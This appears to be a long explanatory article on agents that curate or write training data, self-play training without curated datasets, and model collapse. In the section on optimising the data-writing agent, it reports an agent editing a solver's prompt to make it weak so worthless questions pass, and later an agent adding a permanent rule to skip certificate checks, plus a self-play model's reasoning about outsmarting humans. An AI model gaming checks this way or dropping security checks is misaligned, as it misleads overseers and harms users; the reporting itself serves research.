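In seven of the nine combinations of agent and starting model in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the highest score on the visible tests came before the last round. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *RSIBench-Data*, where agents design the training data as well as select it. Four agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, each tried to improve one open model on six benchmarks of coding, computer use, science and maths. The agents could ask Claude Opus 4.8 to write worked demonstrations. Each run had 16 hours and $500 for training.

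Twenty of the 24 resulting models beat the untrained one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best agent raised the score from 12% to 46%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two of the four agents made the model worse. The official scores came from the same test questions the agents had used to choose between attempts, so some of the gains may be smaller on new questions. Some of the improvement also presumably comes from imitating a stronger model, regardless of who arranged the demonstrations.

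In 10 of the 24 runs, no later attempt beat the first, even though the agents had read the scores and the records of what went wrong. Meng and colleagues emphasise that 18 of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt ended below it. That result is less informative, because a final attempt can't beat the best one by definition, and a series of noisy attempts with no trend would usually end below its peak.

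The team also tried having Kimi K2.6 improve itself. The first attempt that produced a score reached only 8%, because the agent's conversion script had dropped the results of tool calls from the training data. Repairs raised the score to 21%, still below the untrained model's 33%. As a check, the agent then trained the model on a single tiny example, which barely changed the weights, and that version scored 22%. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the training or testing setup rather than the data.

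### Writing questions that a model can learn from

Models were writing training examples before any of these agents existed. In Self-Instruct (2023), a language model starts with a small set of example requests and writes many more, and simple rules discard the invalid and near-duplicate ones. Later versions gave the model a document to work from, to reduce invented content and increase variety, or had it reason step by step before writing. Other methods use no source documents and have models set problems for themselves. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autodata* that the earlier methods did not directly control how difficult the questions were.

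Kulikov and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the better attempts. A question's difficulty matters because if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is little to tell them apart, and the model learns almost nothing.

Their system at Meta tests each question on two models before accepting it. A main agent gives a research paper to a "challenger", which writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempts the question three times. If its score is low enough, a model about a hundred times larger, Qwen3.5-397B, also makes three attempts. A judge marks the answers, and the main agent and the challenger use its comments to write a different question. Kimi K2.6 plays all the roles except the two solvers. For computer science papers, the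 system accepts a question if:

- the large model averages at least 0.65
- the small model averages below 0.50
- the difference is at least 0.20

Suppose the paper describes a way to shrink a language model by cutting out parts of it. The questions and scores here are invented, but they follow the course that Kulikov and colleagues describe:

| Round | Question | Small model | Large model | Outcome |
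|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are the benefits of shrinking a language model? | 0.74 | not run | rejected as too easy |
| 2 | By how much did accuracy fall on the third test? | 0.10 | 0.20 | rejected because the large model fails too |
| 3 | Why does the method readjust the remaining weights after each cut, and not once at the end? | 0.40 | 0.75 | accepted |

The small model can answer the first question from general knowledge. The second depends on a number that nobody could work out. A model that can reason about the method does better on the third. In the real runs, 80% of rejected rounds failed because the question was too easy, and 13% because the large model couldn't reliably answer it. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. The runs produced 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers, and a final check for leaked answers and faulty marking schemes reduced those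 to 1,300.

Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model on these questions, and trained another copy on the same number of questions that the challenger had written in a single attempt. They tested both on unused questions of each kind:

| Training data | Score on single-attempt questions | Score on questions from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Single-attempt questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
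| Questions from the loop | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The loop's questions were better training data even for the other kind of test. One weakness is that Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions, supplied the rewards during training and marked the final tests, so the trained model may have learned partly to give answers that Kimi scores highly. A second experiment, on legal reasoning, reduces that concern because it used a benchmark written by legal experts, and both GPT-5 and Kimi marked the answers. Under GPT-5's marking, the small model's score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on single-attempt questions and to 0.441 after training on the loop's questions. The untrained large model scored 0.404.

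Unlike the computer science questions, the single-attempt legal questions were too hard for the small model, which averaged 0.159 and often scored zero on every try. Most would still have passed the three thresholds easily, because the large model did well and the gap between the two models was wide. The researchers therefore replaced the fixed thresholds for law with a judge model that assessed whether a question would be useful for training. The loop then made the questions easier for the small model and narrowed the gap.

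The benefit was smaller on maths and physics. Average accuracy on an outside benchmark rose by 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for training on an existing set of synthetic problems. On another test, for more than half of the questions that the model got right only after training, the untrained model had run out of space before finishing its answer. Training had made the model more concise, which is useful but different from improving its reasoning.

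### Optimising the agent that writes the data

Kulikov and colleagues also automated improvements to the agent's instructions. An outer program had Kimi K2.6 read records of failed questions, diagnose why they failed and edit the prompts. The program kept an edit only if more questions passed on papers set aside for checking. Over 233 attempts, the share of questions that passed rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

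Some of the edits were sensible rules that a human might have written, such as rejecting any question that a solver could answer without reading the paper. In a less obvious edit, the program removed deductions for errors from the marking schemes, because the deductions lowered the large model's scores without separating the two models any better. Other edits only fixed formatting faults that had broken the marking. The 79.6% measures how often questions met the criteria, which were looser here than in the main experiment. It doesn't measure how much a model would learn from the questions.

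The agents also found ways to meet the criteria without writing useful questions. In some runs, the main agent edited the small model's prompt to tell it to be weak, which produced a large gap between the two models but a worthless question. The team then restricted what the agent could change, but describes the problem as only partly solved.

### How often an agent gets the difficulty right

Training results describe a whole batch of data, but companies that sell training tasks deliver them one at a time, and their customers accept or reject each one. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on that job and involves no training. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Yuan and colleagues, which appeared in the same month.

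The agent receives an existing task and records of a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempting it six times. It has 45 minutes to write one new task that exercises similar behaviour. The new task must include a working environment and a verifier. The score is

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, such as a verifier that never checks the answer or a problem that merely copies the original with new names. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task between one and four times in six, and 0 if not. Quality depends on a hidden list of behaviours that the target model showed on the original task, such as trusting the newer of two conflicting sources without reading whether it replaces the older one. With N behaviours on the list,

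quality = min(1, behaviours provoked ÷ (0.6 × N, rounded up))

so provoking three out of five earns full marks.

One original task required an alert about a particular customer's email. The target model solved it in all six attempts, so it had nothing to learn from the task. The agent running on Kimi K3 rewrote the task as a shift handover, in which the model had to read the overnight warning emails and list every critical incident still open at 7 a.m., taking into account that later emails may have closed earlier incidents. The target model solved this version in two of six attempts, so the task received the full score. It would have scored zero if the model had solved it five times.

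Most deliveries did score zero. Each agent wrote 48 tasks:

| Model running the agent | Right difficulty | Passed the gate, of those | Quality of the rest | Score out of 100 | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.97 | 18.4 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 0.83 | 17.7 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100% | 0.95 | 13.9 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.70 | 13.0 | $18.69 |
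| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.93 | 9.7 | $4.81 |

The agents were good at provoking the right behaviour and bad at judging difficulty. Six attempts give a rough measurement, but that explains little of the failure. If the target model had an even chance on every attempt, the probability of one to four successes would be

1 − (1 + 6 + 1) ÷ 64 = 87.5%

so a well-pitched task would usually pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only agent writing for itself, hit the right difficulty most often, but mainly by staying so close to the original that the gate rejected more than half of those tasks.

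Luo and colleagues read the records of every session and found the same mistakes in all five agents. The agents added a catch to a task and then explained it in the instructions to keep the task fair. They spent most of the session studying the target model's past attempts, which left little time to test their own task. Some ran a test, edited the task based on the result, and submitted the new version without testing it again.

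With 180 minutes, Kimi K3's score rose from 18.4 to 54.1, while the cost of a usable task hardly changed, at $12.62. These longer runs also used the model's highest reasoning setting, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain. The improvement came mostly from getting the difficulty right, which fits what Kulikov and colleagues found. Their system needed 6.6 rounds per accepted question, but each test used a small model answering a written question, so testing many drafts was practical. When the target model needs a long time for each attempt, an agent with 45 minutes may not finish even one cycle of testing and revision.

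### Tasks that no program can mark

Unlike a task about email incidents, an analysis of a bank's accounts usually has no answer that a program can check, and experts still write most training tasks of that kind. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of agents to write them from public documents such as company filings and court records.

VADE works out the answer before it writes the question. One agent builds an analysis from quoted passages, and code checks that every quotation appears in the source and that the arithmetic is correct. A second agent receives the passages but not the conclusions, which it tries to derive independently. A third compares the two analyses and traces each difference to its cause. An agent writes the question and a detailed marking scheme only once the two analyses agree, and other agents then review both. Most of this work ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

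Two reviewers with backgrounds in finance examined 186 of the finance tasks and confirmed substantive problems in 12, so 93.5% passed. Nine of the 12 problems concerned unfair marking rather than factual errors. That is far better than the one in five that Luo and colleagues found for their best agents, but the two figures measure different things. The reviewers saw only finished tasks, after the system had discarded about two candidates for each one it delivered and repaired at least three-quarters of those it kept. They also judged accuracy and fairness, not whether the difficulty suited a particular model. A typical task used 24.4 million tokens.

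Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B on successful solutions to 400 of the tasks. Its pass rate rose from 6.7% to 21.3% on 75 tasks not used in training, and from 29.6% to 51.9% on a separate public benchmark for finance agents.

### What people still fixed

In all of these studies, researchers made some of the curation decisions in advance.

| Study | Models that ran the agents | What the agents decided | What people fixed |
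|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.5 | Which examples to keep | Pool, number of examples, training recipe, tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.7, Kimi 3 and four others | How to repair, organise or write examples | Source data, 24-hour limit, training recipe, visible and hidden tests |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Which public datasets to use, some training settings | Five subjects, tests, five rounds, amount of data per round |
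| Meng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | What the model should practise, which demonstrations to use, some training settings | Six benchmarks, starting examples, time and money, source of the demonstrations |
| Kulikov and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | Questions, answers, marking schemes | Source documents, the two solvers, acceptance thresholds for computer science |
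| Luo and colleagues | Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One new task at a time | Original tasks, time limit, list of defects, difficulty range |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks, answers, marking schemes | Professional fields, kinds of source, order of the checks |

Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The difficulty scores seem especially likely to be out of date, given how much Kimi K3 improved with more time. The last column records how researchers designed the experiments rather than what agents were unable to do. Agents have already taken over some of what it lists. In the legal experiment, for example, a judge model with no fixed thresholds decided which questions to accept.

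Acceptance criteria also needed more human attention than the table suggests, because the first version often didn't work. In an early run of their benchmark, Luo and colleagues found that every task provoking all the listed behaviours was a copy of its original, so they lowered the requirement to 60%. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, was supposed to reject copies, but it passed tasks that differed from the original only in their nouns, on the grounds that the solver would have something new to work out. Of the eight such tasks the researchers measured, six shared 74% to 94% of the original's words in the same order. The researchers then gave the judge a word-by-word comparison and made rejection automatic for tasks in which only names had changed.

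## Learning without a curated dataset

The agents in those experiments still started with material that people had gathered. A stronger claim is that models will not need even this material, because they will invent their own exercises or learn from the work they do, leaving no dataset to curate.

### What the rules of a game supplied

The claim has a precedent. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a human Go champion using neural networks, tree search and games against itself. Its successor AlphaZero then learned chess, shogi and Go without any human data, as *SPADE* (2026) recounts.

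AlphaZero didn't need a dataset because it could generate its own training data from the rules of each game. The rules determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and who has won. A program can therefore play as many games as its developer has the computing power for and label each one with the correct result. Playing against itself also kept the difficulty about right, since the opponent improved at the same rate. The rules also defined the goal, so nobody had to decide what counted as winning. Most requests to a language model have no such rules, so researchers had to find a substitute.

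### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python. Each task comes from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that would produce a given output.
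- In induction, it writes the program, based on a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs.

In a made-up example, a program reverses a word and drops the last letter of the result, so "lamp" becomes "pma". The answer to the deduction task is "pma". For abduction, both "lamp" and "damp" are correct, because Python runs the program on the model's answer and compares only the outputs. For induction, the program the model writes must also work on input-output pairs the model hasn't seen.

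The same model proposes the tasks and solves them:

```
start with one program that returns its input unchanged
have the model write more programs to fill a store of tasks
repeat:
    show the model some past tasks and ask for a different one
    run the new program twice in Python
    reject it if it fails, uses a forbidden package
        or gives two different outputs
    have the model attempt the valid tasks
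    check its answers in Python
    update the model with rewards for proposing and solving
```

The solver's reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that solve the task:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A task that the model never solves or always solves earns 0, and one that it solves half the time earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The reward is highest for tasks that the model solves only rarely, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a single success earns 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

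The results were good for a method that used no outside tasks. These are average scores for models with seven billion parameters:

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
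| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The researchers emphasise that their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. When training started from the plain Qwen model, curated maths problems worked better than self-play, also by 1.8 points. Self-play was clearly better than curated coding problems when training started from the coding model, mostly because practice on code improved that model's maths so much.

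Training the model to propose tasks added little. When the team trained only the solver and prompted the model for new tasks, the plain Qwen model scored 45.4, achieving four-fifths of the full gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having plenty of tasks and a reliable way to check the answers.

Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment" from training a version of Llama 3.1, in which the model's reasoning described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage is weak evidence that the model had that goal. But the rewards covered only correctness, format and task difficulty, so nothing in the training would have discouraged such reasoning. The team concludes that models trained this way still need oversight.

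### R-Zero and the problem of marking one's own work

Absolute Zero depends on Python to check answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without any outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

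1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

This peaks at 1 when half of the answers agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. The Solver then trains on the questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

A model with four billion parameters improved for three rounds and then got worse. The last column is the share of the agreed answers that were right, according to Google's Gemini:

| Training steps | Average maths score | Agreed answers that were right |
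|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | – |
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

As the questions got harder, the majority answer was wrong more often, so the Solver trained on more of its own errors. This can't fully explain the decline, because the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when about 70% of its majority answers were still right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety.

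He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why rewards based on a model's own agreement tend to run out. Suppose that the model gives its favourite answer with probability p. Rewarding that answer pushes the probability towards

w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p)

where w is greater than 1 and depends on the training settings. If w is 2, a probability of 0.60 moves towards 0.75, and then from 0.75 towards 0.86. Whether the answer is right doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Training makes the model surer of what it already believed, which helps only when its first guess is usually correct.

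Their experiments fit this account. They trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, and training changed whether its preferred answer was correct on only three. On a larger set of problems, rewarding the majority answer at first worked as well as using the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team tuned five such methods, and training collapsed after around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. They consider outside checkers, such as compilers, more promising because these don't become less reliable as the model improves.

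R-Zero may be most useful as a complement to human data. Huang and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter model scored about 49 after training with either R-Zero or a human-labelled set alone, and 51.3 after R-Zero followed by the labelled set.

### Self-play that runs for longer

Training can plateau even with a perfect checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which software can check mathematical proofs. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, it learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined several statements with "or". These theorems were hard and checkable but did little to help the solver with the problems the team cared about.

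To address this, the team showed the proposer a theorem the solver couldn't yet prove and asked for a simpler, related one. Another copy of the model, the Guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward became the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. A theorem the solver proves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty score of 0.75, so if the Guide scores it 0.2, the reward drops to 0.15.

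With this change, training kept improving for 200 rounds. The fitted curve still levels off, but at a solve rate 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning would reach. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it trained on those theorems and had up to 1,600 attempts at each. Even so, the result shows that self-play can get much further than R-Zero's 45 steps.

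*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-play to search and reports agents that match or beat strong supervised ones without any curated questions and answers. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as a set of reference tasks would. With a seven-billion-parameter coding model, this reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths. But the reference tasks came from outside the self-play loop, so the improvement relied on a small curated dataset.

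### Learning from use

An agent that people use every day might not need to invent exercises. *Echo* (2026) notes that products such as Cursor and Claude Code already give developers easy access to huge amounts of real experience, and Zhao and colleagues end their paper by welcoming an "era of experience". Most agents still learn little from their own use. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) reports that they stay largely the same between sessions and proposes updating their weights while the user is away, for example overnight.

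One difficulty is that real users rarely ask for the same job twice. They look at the result, perhaps say what is wrong with it, and move on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this constraint, with 3,800 office and research tasks that arrive one after another. The agent gets one attempt at each task, then one score with a comment. The test measures how much better the agent does, on average, than a copy that never learns.

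A single attempt gives the agent little to learn from, because even an accurate score doesn't show what a better attempt would look like. Tan and colleagues therefore had the agent repeat each task later, in saved copies of the original files. The agent used the one piece of feedback it had to write a marking scheme, graded its repeat attempts with it, and learned from the differences between those attempts. Of the methods they compared, this produced the largest improvement, both on later tasks in the stream and on unseen tasks.

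The "users" in this experiment were a model with a hidden marking scheme, and the researchers call the setup an idealised simplification. Real users may change their minds or approve work with errors they haven't noticed. If they approve an error, the agent would build its own marking scheme on it and repeat it in every practice attempt.

Agents can also learn without any change to their weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents kept a store of past experience, which remained useful when the researchers gave it to a different model. Such a store is easier to audit and correct than a model's weights, because someone can inspect it and delete a bad entry.

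### What "zero data" leaves out

R-Zero bypasses the bottleneck of finding and labelling data only in the last stage of training, although one of its creators told VentureBeat that the method "entirely bypasses" it. AlphaZero started from nothing, but Absolute Zero and R-Zero started with language models that had already been through pretraining, which relies heavily on human text. R-Zero's Challenger, for example, is prompted to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and not to copy famous ones. A model could hardly follow those instructions without having read about competitions, students and famous problems.

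The starting model also affects how much self-play can achieve. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the seven-billion-parameter coding model but only 3.2 to a Llama model of similar size. He et al. likewise found that the timing of the collapse depended mainly on what the model had learned beforehand.

People also made choices that took the place of selecting examples. Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three kinds of task, the forbidden packages, and the rule that a program must always give the same output. Because of that rule, the model gets no practice with programs that involve chance. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes its method for teaching tool use as "zero-data", but each round starts from a given description of the domain.

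Bailey and colleagues had to do work very close to ordinary curation. They sampled 5,000 theorems from an existing collection and used GPT-5 mini to remove those that were impossible to prove, which left 3,323. To write the Guide's instructions, they ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and told the Guide to mark down the faults they noticed.

In self-play, people choose the environment and the reward instead of the data. A single choice, like the grading prompt for a quality filter, can affect everything the model learns from. A bad reward influences every update, whereas one bad document in a pool of billions probably does little harm.

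### What an auditor would examine instead

An auditor of a self-play system would start with the verifier, the program that checks answers. It may be only a few pages long, and an auditor can test it by submitting answers known to be wrong. Luo and colleagues list faults to look for, including tasks that nobody can solve and answers that a model can reach without doing the work.

The environment needs checking too, because an agent can learn a bad habit from it even when every task looks harmless. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent rewrites another's instructions. Some of the test websites used self-signed certificates, meaning that no outside body had vouched for their identity. In response, the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept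 the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests.

Auditors would also want the tasks themselves, which they can get only if the developer kept a log. The tasks depend on the model's weights when it wrote them, so rerunning the program may produce a different set. Reading the whole log is often impractical. The main run by Bailey and colleagues produced more than six billion tokens, which one person would need about 300,000 hours to read at the speed used earlier. Tracking simple statistics is more realistic. The team noticed the decline in its theorems partly by plotting their length and counting how many conclusions contained "or".

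Learning without a curated dataset is much harder where no program can check the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero doesn't suit creative writing or conversation. Majority voting doesn't work there either, because two good essays won't match. The usual substitute is a judge model, but the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the judge's competence limits these rewards. It also reports research suggesting that self-play collapses by default when either the filter on new tasks or the link between reward and reality fails.

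For medical or legal advice, someone with the right expertise has to read a sample of the verifier's decisions and identify the mistakes, because an auditor can't test it by running it on a few wrong answers. Self-play was supposed to make this slow checking of individual items unnecessary.

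## What happens when models train their successors

A model trained on synthetic or model-selected data may then write or select the training data for its successor. Over several generations, sampling can lose rare material by chance, and selection can steadily push the data towards whatever the curator model scores highly.

### How small sampling errors add up

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. The simplest example uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a language model, so there are only two numbers to learn: the mean, and the variance, which measures how spread out the values are.

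```
take n samples from the real data
repeat:
    mean = average of the samples
    variance = average squared distance from that mean
    throw the samples away
    draw n new samples from a normal distribution
        with this mean and variance
```

Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the calculated variance tends to be a little too small. Its expected value is (n − 1) ÷ n of the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note. Every round shrinks it again by the same factor:

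expected variance after t rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and less than 1% after 500.

Statisticians usually correct the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. That keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still falls to zero in practically every run. A quantity that rises or falls by half each round, with equal chances, behaves similarly. Its average never changes, yet one rise and one fall leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. After many rounds, almost every run is close to zero, and a few runs with enormous values keep the average constant. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) plotted 25 runs with the corrected formula and 100 samples per round, and the spread went to zero in all of them.

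They also worked out how long this takes. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to n, so with millions of samples the collapse is very slow. For words, the speed depends on rarity. If a word occurs λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

A word that occurs 100 times has at least an 86% chance of lasting 50 rounds. For a word that occurs once in a large corpus, the chance is about 2% to 6%. A lost word never comes back, because the next model gives it a probability of zero.

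*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea widely known. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance got only slightly worse.

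They generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse faster. Beam search looks for highly likely continuations instead of sampling at random, so unusual text had little chance of reaching the next generation. This kind of bias matters much more than a limited number of samples. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated a normal distribution with biased sampling, and the variance collapsed rapidly even with 10,000 samples per round. By the formula above, sampling error alone would have removed only about 1% of the variance in 100 rounds.

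### Keeping the original data

These experiments mostly discard the old data every round, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each model's output to all the earlier data. They pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, each generation got worse at predicting real test stories, but when they accumulated it, the error stayed level or fell.

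GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment. So a fixed starting point protected the later models, and it didn't have to be human writing.

The same paper explains the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the error of the first model. After t rounds, the expected error is:

- c × t if each new dataset replaces the last
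- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) if the data accumulate

When data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total. Their noise moves the model 1/i as far as it would if they replaced the earlier data, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 1.63 times the original with accumulation and 100 times with replacement. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

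Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that isn't the whole explanation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate, the models still got worse, though more slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026), a thesis, gives an exact condition for the normal distribution when only the latest samples survive. With M₁, M₂ and so on for the number of samples in each round, the variance goes to zero if the sum

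1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + …

is infinite. Adding 100 more samples every round is not enough to prevent this. Doubling the number every round is, but the surviving distribution can still differ from the original.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. The model's error kept rising, although much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

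Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions such as deleting old data. They take the loss of rare material more seriously. The accumulation results don't rule it out, because average error can stay flat while a model gets worse at unusual cases.

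Developers also collect new text from a web that now contains plenty of synthetic writing. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) object in *SynthSentry* that strategies based on keeping real data assume someone can tell it apart from synthetic data. But the two don't need separate treatment in these models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on all the real and synthetic data together, without labels. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for a normal distribution, the estimates eventually converge on the true values if any fixed share of each new batch is real, even when nobody knows which items are real.

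Convergence can be very slow, however. If more than half of each batch is real, the estimate of the mean improves as fast as it would with no synthetic data. Below half, with batches of equal size and a real share r, its squared error after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−2r). At r = 10%, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds. At r = 1%, it takes 2⁵⁰ times as many, or about a million billion. So identifying synthetic text is still useful, even though convergence doesn't require it.

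When models learn from one another, it also matters which of them supplies the data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources. It collapses if any chain of training data leads back to an unstable source. An auditor would therefore want to know which model generated the data and where that model got its own training data.

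### Checking synthetic data before reusing it

Developers can also check a model's output before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this by training a model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space), then training a second model on the first one's answers. Without checks, the second model did worse than the first, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first had learned from. When a verifier selected the examples, the second model could overtake the first even if the verifier made many mistakes. This happened at a verifier quality of around 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means no verification.

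*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses why this works, again with linear regression. Filtering reduces the random errors in the synthetic data, but it also pulls the data towards whatever the verifier accepts. The new model improves when the reduction in random errors outweighs this bias.

That balance can change over time. In R-Zero, the majority answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. Random errors tend to cancel out across many examples, but a verifier that makes the same mistake every time will pass it on to every generation.

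### What repeated selection does

Selection can change the data even when the selector makes no mistakes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a public dataset of pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney offers a user four pictures, the user asks for a larger version of one, and JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from pictures that people preferred, although nobody set out to teach it their preferences.

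Suppose each output x has a reward r(x), and the curator picks one output from a set of candidates with a probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model then learns to imitate the selected outputs. With many candidates, the share of output x changes by this rule:

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) ÷ average of e^r over all outputs

As an invented example, take a model that gives long answers half the time and short answers the other half. The curator slightly favours long ones, with e^r equal to 1.5 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. In a direct comparison, it would pick the long answer 60% of the time. After one round, the share of long answers is

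0.5 × 1.5 ÷ (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.6

The table shows what happens if the process continues, including versions in which the curator compares only two candidates or in which the original mixture makes up half of the training data every round:

| Round | Share of long answers, many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
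| 2 | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 59% |

After ten rounds, a mild preference for longer answers has almost eliminated short ones. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger dataset doesn't slow this loss, although it does slow the loss caused by sampling error. For a developer with trillions of tokens, selection is therefore probably a more pressing problem than sampling error.

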